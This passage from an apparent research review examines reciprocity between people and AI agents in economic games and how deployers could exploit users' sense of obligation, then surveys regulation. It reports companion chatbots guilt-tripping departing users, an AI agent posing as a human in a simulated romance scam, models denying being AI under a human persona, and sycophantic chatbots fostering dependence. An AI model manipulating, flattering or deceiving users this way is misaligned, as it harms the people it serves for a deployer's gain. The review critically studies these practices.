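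Confusion is a poor explanation for people's behavior in the trust game, because the second mover chooses between two clearly stated outcomes. Confused players would also treat humans and AI alike, but people treat the two differently.

### Whether the behaviour follows a norm

Yasseri and colleagues distinguish between responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate. After a round of mutual cooperation, Cogoni and colleagues' participants were about as likely to cooperate again with a roulette wheel as with a human or a computer. Presumably none of them felt obliged to the wheel, so cooperating after a partner has cooperated is weak evidence of obligation. This applies to most of the repeated games with robots and bots, and to matching in public goods games.

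Evidence that people feel obliged has to come from those who pay to return a favour when they can expect nothing more from the partner. The second movers who returned an AI's trust did so, as did the 22 percent who repaid an AI's pure kindness in the game called Reciprocity. Neither game had a dictator control, so some of these people may just have been generous. Von Schenk and colleagues estimated reciprocity separately from generosity, and found that reciprocity disappeared when no human received the machine's money. People seem to feel obliged mostly to a person behind the machine.

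A norm also depends on what people think others do and approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou's ratings show that people share views about how an AI delegate should behave, though not about whether anyone should repay it. In the experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues with fair and overly friendly agents, participants' guesses about how often others cooperated were the best predictor of their own cooperation. A norm would produce this pattern, but people also tend to assume that others are like themselves, so the guesses may reflect participants' choices rather than cause them.

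*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) used a repeated public goods game in which three people played with one bot labelled either human or AI. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not. This suggests that a norm of cooperation persists when an AI joins. But each player also had two human groupmates, so a norm that covers only people could be enough to keep everyone contributing.

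Bicchieri's test, which changes what participants believe others do, would give stronger evidence of a norm. None of the experiments with AI partners described here used it, so calling the behaviour a norm is still an inference.

The evidence for a norm of repaying AI is stronger in Japan than in the United States. Japanese second movers repaid an AI almost as often as a human, and Japanese participants who exploited an AI felt guiltier about it than Americans did. If Americans have such a norm, most of them break it and feel little guilt.

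## Effects on cooperation in mixed groups of people and AI

People in a group respond to several partners at once, often without knowing who did what. They may therefore cooperate with an AI because they are matching the group's overall level of cooperation. If so, a reliable AI could stabilize cooperation in the group and a selfish one could undermine it, even if nobody feels any obligation to a machine.

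### How one member can hold up a group

This example uses the public goods game from the opening section, but each player receives 100 tokens per round. The experimenter multiplies the common pot by 1.5 and divides it equally among the four players, so each contributed token returns 0.375 tokens to every player and the contributor loses a net 0.625.

Suppose three of the four players are people who each give 50 tokens in the first round. In each later round, they give 90 percent of what the other three players gave on average in the round before. The small shortfall makes contributions shrink over time, as they usually do in this game. The fourth player is either an AI or another person like the first three.

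| Fourth player | Each person gives in round 5 | Each person gives in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that always gives 100 | 72 | 75 |
| AI that matches the people's average | 36 | 24 |
| Another person of the same kind | 33 | 19 |
| AI that never gives | 6 | less than 1 |

By the end, each person in a group with the generous AI earns about 147 tokens a round, while the AI's owner, who receives its tokens, earns about 122. Both earn more than the 100 they would get if contributions collapsed. The matching AI barely slows the decline in contributions, because it lowers its own as the others lower theirs.

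In the experiment on norms from the previous section, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*) had groups of three people play ten rounds of this game with a bot labelled human or AI. The bot always gave everything, always matched the group's average or never gave anything.

The 236 participants gave 40 to 50 tokens at first and gradually reduced this to between 30 and 40, whichever label they saw. Mutzner and colleagues estimated the label's effect at between 3.8 tokens in one direction and 3.0 in the other. That range is probably too narrow, because their analysis treated participants as independent even though they played in about 80 groups and influenced one another. After the group game, participants cooperated about equally often in a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed groupmate, whether or not their group had included an "AI".

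It is more surprising that the bot's behaviour hardly mattered. The example above predicts a gap of about 75 tokens between groups with a generous bot and groups with a selfish one, but the real groups differed by only a few tokens. One steady contributor can sustain cooperation in a group of strong conditional cooperators, but real participants responded to others' contributions much more weakly than the people in the example. For every extra token the others had given, participants gave only 0.14 more in the next round, and their own previous contributions were a better predictor of what they would give. If the 0.14 refers to the average of the other three members, replacing a selfish bot with a generous one would raise each person's contribution by only about 7 tokens in the long run.

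### What a total conceals

Participants in this experiment saw only the group's total contribution. If you gave 50 tokens and the total was 200, the AI may have given 100 and the two other people 25 each, or the AI may have given nothing and the people 75 each. You can't reward a generous AI or take advantage of it without treating the other two members the same way. The AI's presence is also a weaker reason to give less, since two thirds of what your tokens produce for others still goes to people.

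This second reason probably matters a lot. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), nearly 2,000 people played a similar game in groups of four for 20 rounds. All the players were people, but some were told that their three partners were machines. They gave less than those who knew their partners were people, even when everyone saw only the group's total. In an exploratory comparison, participants who were told that only one or two of their partners were machines gave as much as those in all-human groups. Hiding individual contributions therefore isn't enough to stop people from giving less when they think their partners are machines, but having at least one other person in the group might be.

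None of these experiments showed people in a mixed group what each member contributed. Mutzner and colleagues expect that the label could matter again if people could see what the AI contributed.

### Rewards, punishments and the urge to test a machine

Makovi and colleagues also varied what participants saw and could do after each round. The table gives the machine penalty, which here means the gap in contributions between groups of supposed humans and groups of supposed machines.

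| What participants could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each member gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Also pay to reward a member | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also pay to punish a member | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also pay to do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions in both kinds of group, so the gap stayed. It disappeared only when participants could use both.

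The researchers' explanation is tentative because they looked for it after seeing this result. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines gave less in the next round, as if to test whether the rewards would continue. People who thought they were playing with humans did not do this. The testing stopped once punishment was also possible. The threat of punishment seems to have been enough to stop it, since participants used only 2 to 4 percent of their chances to punish.

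Having both tools rather than only one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in the groups of supposed machines and lowered them by 1.0 in the groups of supposed humans. The drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, about a third of the reduction in the gap between the two kinds of group came from people cooperating less with one another.

### Agreeing on what people owe a machine

Rewards and punishments support a norm only if people agree on what deserves them. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, studied a chain of decisions that could include bots:

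1. A Helper decides whether to share money with a Beneficiary who has none.
2. A Punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half the money of a Helper who refused to share.
3. A Trustor learns what the Helper or the Punisher did, and decides how much money to entrust to them.

Helpers shared with a human Beneficiary 86 percent of the time and with a bot 59 percent of the time. Punishers punished 48 percent of Helpers who refused a human and 27 percent of those who refused a bot. Sharing with a human raised trust in the Helper by 54 percentage points compared with refusing, but sharing with a bot raised it by only 36, mainly because Trustors were more forgiving of Helpers who had refused a bot. Punishing a Helper who refused a human raised trust in the Punisher by 21 points, compared with 5 for punishing one who refused a bot.

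People have less to gain at every step by treating a bot well, or by insisting that others do. In a follow-up, Trustors who believed that most others thought one should help favored helpful people more strongly when deciding whom to trust. In two more studies, telling Trustors that most people held this view tended, under certain conditions, to reduce the difference in how they treated bots and humans.

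This comes close to Bicchieri's test for a norm, but trustors learned only what others approve of, not what others do. The researchers also measured trust rather than willingness to share with a bot.

Reputation also works less well when bots are around. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, studied networks in which people tend to help those known for helping others. People were less generous when they knew that the network included bots, which the researchers explain by saying that people don't think bots deserve help the way humans do. Each favour in these networks goes to one member, whereas a common pot benefits everybody, which may be why a few bots reduced generosity here but not in the public goods games.

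### Suspecting that others use AI

AI can also weaken cooperation in groups made up entirely of people. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) told some participants at the University of Bonn that nobody in their group of four could use AI. They told others that they couldn't use it but some of their groupmates could. In a public goods game played once, with 20 tokens each, participants who were told nobody could use AI gave 9.53 tokens on average, while those told some groupmates could gave 7.39, or 22 percent less. The paper reports a 29 percent difference because it divides by the lower number.

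The same participants also played a weakest-link game, in which they divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. Each private hour pays one coin. Each joint hour pays every member 1.6 coins, but only up to the number of hours contributed by the member who gives least, so nobody gains by free-riding on the others. Contributing an extra hour pays off on average only if the chance that everybody else matches it is above 62.5 percent.

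Average effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4, although Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help by making groupmates better at understanding the logic of the game.

Participants were about as likely as before to be conditional cooperators. The main change was in how they saw the others. They felt more distant from groupmates who might use AI. In the public goods game they thought others would approve of lower contributions, and in the weakest-link game they expected less effort from others. Conditional cooperators give less when they expect others to give less, so this doubt can spread through a group even if no one becomes more selfish.

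These participants also knew that others had a tool they were denied, and they may have objected to that more than to AI itself. By contrast, Dvorak and colleagues found that people treated the other side no worse when they couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was deciding for it. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a team study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which automated co-workers lowered trust and effort even though they did the work better than people.

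### Choosing whom to deal with

Outside the laboratory, people can often leave a bad partner for a better one, which rewards cooperation even if nobody feels obliged to return favours. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 975 participants. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or send them to one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates one question and read their answers.

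In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. When nobody was told which candidates were bots, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates returned 11.4, yet selectors chose the two about equally often. Selectors expected 13.7 points from the bots and 12.8 from people. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors partly credited people with the bots' generosity and partly blamed bots for people's stinginess. The bots were easy to spot in principle because their answers were more than twice as long as people's. Always choosing the longer answer would have picked a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that included one.

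When icons showed which candidates were bots, selectors chose bots 36 percent of the time and people 53 percent in the first two rounds. In the last five rounds, they chose bots 54 percent of the time and people 39 percent. Disclosure therefore hurt the bots at first but helped them later, because it let selectors learn which kind of candidate returned more.

Selectors gain from choosing bots, because an investment in a bot returns about 19 points, compared with 11 for a human. Human candidates lose, because a candidate nobody picks gets nothing. In the ten-round version they returned less, rather than returning more to win selectors back. This protected their earnings for a while, but in an 18-round version their earnings fell in the second half. Candidates were anonymous and changed partners every round, so a person who returned more improved the reputation of all human candidates but gave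 up the points alone. Competition from bots didn't solve this public goods problem.

Selectors resemble the first movers in Karpus and colleagues' trust games, who were as willing to trust an AI as a person. Selectors chose bots because it was profitable, and they never had to repay one. Jiang and colleagues caution that companies may give future agents aims other than being helpful, so people who have learned to prefer bots may later meet less generous ones.

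### What people carry over to one another

People who have dealt with a machine may treat the next person differently. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 people in the United States. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as a bot or a human, though a program made the choices in both cases. They then played ten rounds with another participant.

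Those who had played a "bot" cooperated less with the new person. The estimates imply that someone who would have cooperated 60 percent of the time after playing a supposed human would start at about 42 percent after a "bot" in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second.

The figure from the second experiment is more reliable. In the first experiment, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was also fake, which gave them a good reason to cooperate less. Harrell and Traeger also paired them with someone who had just played a bot too, which may have amplified the effect. In the second experiment they paired people at random, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. Before the game began, participants felt less empathy for a bot than for a partner they believed was human, and this accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation.

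People cooperated more with the next person after playing with a program that used tit-for-tat or always cooperated than after playing with one that chose at random, and they cooperated less after playing with one that always defected. In the second experiment, the increase from tit-for-tat had faded by the fifth round with the new partner, and the increase from constant cooperation had faded by the third. The decrease from constant defection appeared around the fourth round and lasted.

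Bots and supposed humans had similar effects in this respect. A cooperative bot can therefore offset the negative effect of dealing with a bot at all, at least for a few rounds, but a cooperative person would have helped more.

Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents*, found a more encouraging result in a game without money. The 401 participants collected tokens on a grid, where a player could get trapped in a room until somebody else freed them. In the first two rounds, a robot or a supposed human freed some participants. In the last two rounds, they met new trapped players. The table shows how many participants freed these players in round three and in round four.

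| Participant's earlier experience | Freed a human | Freed a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A robot had helped | 67%, 74% | 49%, 55% |
| A human had helped | 67%, 69% | 52%, 65% |
| Nobody had helped | 34%, 37% | 33%, 36% |

People helped by a robot went on to help humans as readily as people helped by a human did, although robots received less help than humans. The comparison with people whom nobody had helped probably exaggerates the effect of gratitude, because the instructions never mentioned that players could be trapped or freed, so being rescued also taught participants how to rescue. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern after removing 45 people who had never helped and who said they hadn't noticed the problem or hadn't known what to do, but people who had been rescued may still have understood the game better. Rescuing someone also took only a little time, whereas cooperating in Harrell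 and Traeger's game put money at risk.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed the language human teammates shared, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were.

### Whether AI should reciprocate or simply give

Some researchers argue that an AI in a group should reciprocate rather than always give. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) studied this in a model without human participants. According to Yasseri and colleagues' summary, agents that copied players' behaviour lowered the threshold for cooperation. *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026) contrasts these agents with ones that cooperate unconditionally.

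The four-player game above shows why copying can encourage contributions. A selfish player who contributes a token gets only 0.375 back and so loses by contributing. If one groupmate is an AI that copies this player's contribution in the next round, the player gets another 0.375, for a total of 0.75. With two such AIs the total is 1.125, so the player gains by contributing, as long as there is another round. The matching bot in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment gave a much weaker incentive because it followed the group's average. An extra token from one person drew at most a third of a token from the bot, and the person got back about 0.5.

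The case for copying therefore depends on the people in the group. Keen conditional cooperators do best with an AI that always gives, as in the table at the start of this section. Selfish players will take whatever such an AI gives and contribute nothing. Real groups contain both, and some people become more selfish when the giver is a machine. Harrell and Traeger's participants cooperated less with a bot that always cooperated than with a supposed human who did the same, and the gap grew over the ten rounds. Between two players, the repeated-game calculation also favours some retaliation.

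An AI can help a group by giving less, even when it isn't retaliating. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, each player had 30 units to divide among neighbours, and most people tried to return what they had received. Someone who received 20 units from each of two neighbours couldn't do this, because it would take 40 units. Bots that gave less made it easier for people to reciprocate.

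The main practical objection to retaliation is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI both play tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma that pays 70 points each for mutual cooperation, and the person defects once by accident. The AI defects in the next round, the person defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating until one of them slips again. If both occasionally slip, then over a very long game they will spend about a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible outcomes and average 50 points a round instead of 70. An AI that forgives half of all defections does much better, because one accidental defection then disrupts three rounds on average, including the accident itself. Retaliating half the time was still just enough to deter a selfish player in the game Anwar and Georgalos used.

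In a group, an AI may not be able to identify who is at fault. If it sees only the group's total contribution, it can't distinguish a member who misread the instructions from one who is cheating. If it responds by withholding its own contribution, it penalizes every other member, including those who did nothing wrong. When an AI that usually gives 100 tokens gives nothing for one round, each of the other three members loses 37.5 tokens.

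It also leaves its owner 62.5 tokens better off in that round. If several firms pay into a shared flood defence and one lets an AI decide its payments, that firm saves money each time the AI finds that a neighbour has paid too little. The firm therefore has a reason to want an AI that finds fault easily. The neighbours can't tell from the AI's payments whether it is enforcing a rule or looking for excuses to pay less.

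Punishment that costs the punisher money avoids this conflict of interest. In a 2023 study by Makovi and colleagues, a Punisher had to give up a quarter of their own money to punish someone. Bots that did so gained 19 points of trust and humans gained 21, and the difference could be due to chance. People seem willing to accept a machine as an enforcer when it gives up its own money to punish. An AI's owner could create similar conditions by having it keep contributing to the common pot and pay separately to fine a member who doesn't, under a rule that everyone has seen in advance.

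## How companies can profit from users' sense of obligation

A deployer, the company that puts an AI agent in front of users and decides its aims, can turn reciprocity into income in four steps:

1. The agent gives the user something cheap, such as a useful tip or a kind word.
2. The user feels indebted.
3. The agent asks for something, such as a purchase, personal details or a few more minutes in the app.
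4. The deployer collects whatever the user gives.

Shops do much the same with free samples, but a sample costs the shop some stock and a salesperson's time, while a language model can write a friendly, personal message for about a cent or less.

### A favour that pays for itself

Suppose an agent helps a user choose a coffee machine, then suggests a shop that charges $10 more for it than another shop does. If the user buys it there, the deployer earns $20, the extra $10 plus a $10 commission.

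In the formula from the opening section, w is the weight the user puts on the deployer's payoff. Buying elsewhere is worth 0 to the user, and following the agent's suggestion is worth (1 − w) × (−10) + w × 20, or 30w − 10, so the user follows it once w reaches one third. A user whose w is 0.25 buys elsewhere. If the agent's help raises that user's w to 0.35, they follow the suggestion and give up $10 in return for help that cost the deployer a cent.

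A company can profit from doing users favours even if few of them reciprocate. Helping a million people costs $10,000, and the deployer earns $20 from each user who follows its suggestion because of the favour, so it breaks even if 500 do, or one in 2,000. If one in 100 does, the deployer takes in $200,000 and those users together overpay by $100,000. A salesperson who spends $4 worth of time on each customer would have to win over one in five to break even.

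A user who knowingly repays an AI agent's favour isn't obviously a victim, since people tip waiters for similar reasons. But a user who realised that the help was a sales technique might not think of it as kind, so the deployer benefits most when the user doesn't think about why the help was offered.

The user also has to believe that somebody gains from the purchase. Otherwise the $20 drops out of the formula and paying is only a loss. Von Schenk and colleagues estimate that the average giver puts a weight of about 0.24 on the gains of a person who earns through a machine, and roughly 0.13 more after a kind move. Taken at face value, this raises the weight from below one third to just above it. The estimates are probably too high for a company that deploys an agent, because they describe a partner who is worse off than the giver, and few people see a company that way. An agent that seems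 to need something itself, or that makes the user think of a struggling small business, may therefore bring in more money than one that plainly works for a large company.

### Personal details in return for personal details

Companies also want information, and people tend to share personal information with those who have shared theirs. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that people were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer that disclosed something first, and that the order of the questions also mattered. In a second experiment, the exchange affected how people later behaved as consumers, so a company may gain more than the answers themselves.

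Later researchers tested this on working websites. Adam and Klumpe (2019), in *Onboarding with a Chat*, ran a randomised experiment with 2,095 visitors to a German startup's website. Visitors were more likely to give information about themselves if the site had first provided some about itself. The effect was stronger when the requests came in a conversation rather than on a static page. Adam and Benlian, in *From web forms to chatbots*, found similar results for email addresses in a field experiment with 386 people and an online experiment with 182.

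Of all the evidence on commercial use, this comes closest to reciprocity, because the site asks visitors for the same kind of thing it has just given them. Trust could produce the same result, though, since a visitor who has read about a company knows more about who will hold the data. Adam and Benlian found that part of the effect worked through privacy concerns and part through social presence, the feeling of dealing with somebody. The role of social presence fits the explanation that people answer out of habit in conversation.

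Moving some participants to a different computer, as Fogg and Nass did, would help here. If visitors disclosed just as much to a second site that had told them nothing, a good mood or a talkative habit would be a likelier cause than a sense of debt. If they disclosed more only to the first site, they could be feeling indebted to it or trusting it, and it would take a further test to tell which.

### A face that reacts to the offer

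An agent can influence how much people give by reacting to the amount. In *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face* (Terada and Takeuchi, 2017), 26 students in Japan each played an ultimatum game with a small robot. They had a minute to divide 100 points, worth about $10, using a slider. Half saw a simple drawn face that stayed still. For the other half, the corners of the face's mouth moved a second after the slider did, up for generous offers and down for stingy ones.

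Students offered 38.7 points on average to the still face and 51.6 to the moving one. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points. Ten of the 13 students who saw the moving face had realised that a computer program was behind it, but the group still offered half the money. In a follow-up, students believed that a friend in another room was responding through the drawn face. They offered 40.2 points when it was still and 51.1 when it moved, so the reaction mattered about as much from a robot as from a person.

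Reciprocity can't easily explain this, because the robot had done nothing for the students before they chose. They may have felt sorry for it or taken the frown as a warning that it would reject the offer. Terada and Takeuchi suggest that students could also have moved the slider until the face looked neutral, since the mouth was a straight line at exactly 50 points. If so, a designer could raise the offers by drawing the neutral face at 60.

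A payment screen could use the same technique, with a face that droops as the customer lowers the tip. The customer would have no rejection to fear, so any increase in the tip would have to come from sympathy or from wanting to see a contented face. The experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain without the fear of rejection.

### Guilt at the goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or supporters, appeal to obligation more openly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps.

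Five of the six apps answered some farewells with messages that the researchers classed as manipulative, from 13.5 percent of farewells on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The paper's 37 percent average covers only those five. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, never sent such messages, and including it lowers the average to 31 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which about a third of the manipulative messages did. Another fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

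To see whether such messages work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie gave one of six replies, after which participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Polite answers, among those who wrote back | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
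|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | not measured | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 22% | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 44% | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 39% | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 55% | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 54% | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, but begging, the plainest appeal to guilt, added the least time. Neither ratings of guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed after any of the replies. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other manipulative replies, as people told the chatbot off.

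People who wrote back to the chatbot do seem to have felt a weaker kind of obligation, that they owed it an answer. This is closer to Nass and Moon's idea of social habit than to repaying a favour. More than half of those who wrote back to the begging chatbot did so politely, and some reassured it as they left. Across all five manipulative replies, three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

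A user's sense of debt should also grow with what the chatbot has given. De Freitas and colleagues compared people who had chatted for 5 minutes and for 15, and the hint worked equally well on both groups. They did not repeat this comparison with the begging reply, and they accept that guilt could matter more in longer or closer relationships. A 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot is weak evidence about users who have talked to the same character every night for a year.

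Begging works poorly for the deployer because it keeps users 26 seconds longer but makes them much more inclined to quit. The hint keeps them 82 seconds longer without measurably increasing their intention to leave. A company that tests its messages would therefore tend to drop the guilt appeals, which users resent, and keep the messages that hold users longer.

### Kindness from a chatbot that passes as a person

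Criminals already use the four steps on a large scale. In a romance-baiting scam, they spend weeks or months befriending somebody by text, then steer that person into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside such operations, most of them trafficking victims. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on finding and befriending targets. This was the main labour cost, and the befriending consists almost entirely of text messages that a language model could write.

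Gressel and colleagues then simulated the befriending stage. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, believing both were human. One was a trained university staff member. The other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and added typos and delays to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment. Ten of the 22 installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Volunteers also rated the AI higher on trust.

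The evidence for the gap in installations is weaker than it looks. The same people answered both requests, so the gap's statistical significance depends on how many of them installed both apps. A rough calculation gives a p-value somewhere between 0.03 and 0.18. The partners also recommended different apps, with the AI suggesting a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game. The human partners were not experienced scammers and did the texting as part of their regular jobs.

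Because nobody knew an AI was involved, the experiment shows how well a hidden AI can win people over, but not how they treat one they recognise. Those who complied also seem to have acted more from liking and trust than from a sense of debt. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and one called it a very good listener. Installing a recommended productivity app is taking advice, which benefits the user if the advice is good. Victims of a real scam likewise invest because they expect to profit.

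Agreement can be another gift that costs the company little. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants described their side of a personal situation to a chatbot over eight turns, and one version was instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. This flattery made people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. Users who return for more approval bring in income for the deployer even if they feel no obligation.

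### Whether people indulge an AI or exploit it

This is hard to reconcile with the trust game, in which Americans repaid an AI less than half as often as they repaid a person. If people exploit machines more readily than they indulge them, companies might be more at risk from users than users are from companies.

A company can profit from users' sense of obligation even if some users don't return its favours, because users can take less from a shopping agent than second movers could take from the AI in the trust game. There, the AI handed over a choice worth 100 points. A user who takes the agent's free advice and buys the coffee machine elsewhere costs the company a cent, while each grateful user brings in $20. The company's losses on ungrateful users can't exceed the cost of the favours.

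The averages also don't show the people who matter most to a deployer, those who would repay a favour. In the games run by Karpus and colleagues, 34 percent of Americans repaid an AI when doing so required a weight of 0.30, and 22 percent did when it required 0.50. The example requires one third, so if users behaved as people do in these games, between 22 and 34 percent would pay. The real share is surely far lower, because the games involved small bonuses and some of those players would have shared without any favour. But even a share a hundred times lower would exceed the one in 2,000 at which the favours pay for themselves.

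The machine in those games also didn't talk to players, whereas commercial agents do. People who could chat with GPT-5.2 cooperated with it at least as often as with a person.

The objection is stronger against the idea that companies profit from obligation in particular. In the experiments above, curiosity, trust and politeness explain more of what people gave than any feeling of debt, and only the exchange of personal details looks much like reciprocity. Favours may also have less effect as people get used to them. Someone who expects every app to be helpful may see good advice as what the product is for and feel they owe nothing in return.

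When a sense of obligation does lead users to pay, the profit comes from people who are conscientious about returning favours, since users who feel no debt take the advice and pay nothing. Children would also pay more often than adults if they feel indebted to a machine more easily, which the evidence on robots makes plausible.

### Who gets the blame

Companies may also face less anger when an AI does the harm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 770 Americans read about a technology firm that hired almost no women because the screener, either a human resources specialist or an algorithm, had rated women lower. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when the screener was a person and 61 when it was an algorithm, because people thought the algorithm was less prejudiced.

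In another of their experiments, 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing the firm. They rated its liability at 67 if a person had done the screening and 49 if an algorithm had. This difference may be partly sensible, because the lawsuit was about intentional discrimination and a biased algorithm is weaker evidence of what a company intended. Claims of manipulation often depend on intent as well.

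Using an algorithm does not always protect a company from blame. When Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company instead of at the discrimination, they found no clear difference (65 with the algorithm and 60 with the person). People had disliked the firm's use of an algorithm before they heard about any bias. In a further experiment, the algorithm came from a software company known for treating women badly, and outrage rose to the level that a human offender provoked. People seem to blame a machine's makers when they can see a motive. A deployer that earns $20 on a recommendation has an obvious motive if users know about the payment.

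People also give a firm less credit for a good result when an algorithm produced it. When screening led to more equal hiring, people rated the firm less positively if an algorithm had done the screening (42 out of 100) than if a person had (51). If this carries over to favours, users may feel less grateful to a company for its agent's kindness, which would weaken the second of the four steps.

Bigman and colleagues studied onlookers reading about discrimination, and people who have lost money themselves may react differently. The study by De Freitas and colleagues is closer to the commercial case. People who read the begging reply or the one about grabbing the user's arm were more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. People who read the hint, which kept users longest, were no more likely to think so than those who read a neutral goodbye, although they rated the hint as more manipulative.

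### Telling users what they are dealing with

Lawmakers have started with disclosure rules. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. A California law in effect since 2019 prohibits misleading people about whether they are dealing with a bot in order to sell them something.

Labeling an agent as a machine does little against the tactics described above, because most of them work on people who know they are dealing with one. De Freitas and colleagues' participants knew that Jessie was a chatbot, and most of Terada and Takeuchi's students saw through the robot. Honest labels can also leave both sides worse off, as they did with a silent bot in repeated games.

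Labels matter most when an AI would otherwise pass as a person, but people who pass AIs off as human are the least likely to follow a labeling rule. Gressel and colleagues told three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to keep up a human persona, then asked them whether they were AI in five ways, 20 times each. All three denied it every time. Companies that sell access to models could train them to disclose that they are AI whatever their instructions, although a scammer could switch to a model without that training.

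Disclosing the commission is more relevant to the coffee machine. Users learn that the advice may be biased and that the favour had a purpose, which should lower w. But grateful users also learn that the purchase is worth $20 to somebody, which is the only reason to pay in the formula. None of these studies tested which effect is larger. A notice that gives the cheaper price elsewhere would avoid this problem by showing users how much extra they would pay out of gratitude.

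### Bans on manipulation

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned some manipulative AI. The ban applies when purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that violate it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

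Most of the cases here would probably fail the last condition, because losing ten dollars or spending 82 extra seconds in a chat is not significant harm. The Act does count harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that taking a total of $100,000 from 10,000 people qualifies, but it would also have to show that the agent's kindness was a manipulative technique and not just good service. A romance-baiting scam would easily meet the test, though it is already a crime.

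Under the EU's older rules on unfair commercial practices, the test is whether a practice would distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, and significant harm isn't required. This test fits poorly when the average consumer takes the tip and buys elsewhere, and the profit comes from one person in a hundred. The rules do protect groups that are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, but they don't list a strong sense of fairness as a vulnerability.

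### Companion-chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. California requires similar reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. It also lets people harmed by violations sue.

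Neither law prohibits a chatbot from begging a user to stay. An early draft of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use, which might have covered the farewell messages, but legislators removed that requirement. A reminder every three hours also comes too late for a user who says goodbye in the first 15 minutes. Both laws exempt customer-service bots, so they might not cover an agent that recommends coffee machines, however friendly it is.

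A narrower rule, that a chatbot must let users leave when they say goodbye, would be easier to write and check. De Freitas and colleagues' audit shows how a regulator could enforce it, since a few hundred simulated farewells were enough to tell the apps apart. Flourish shows that a companion app can meet such a standard, although it is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the study.

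### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. In many legal systems, they can't keep a commission without the client's knowledge and consent. A similar duty for AI agents would apply to the last of the four steps, where the deployer collects. The deployer would have to recommend the cheaper shop or give the user the $20. Either way, the favour would no longer earn back its cost, and courts wouldn't have to decide what the user felt or whether the agent's kindness was manipulative.

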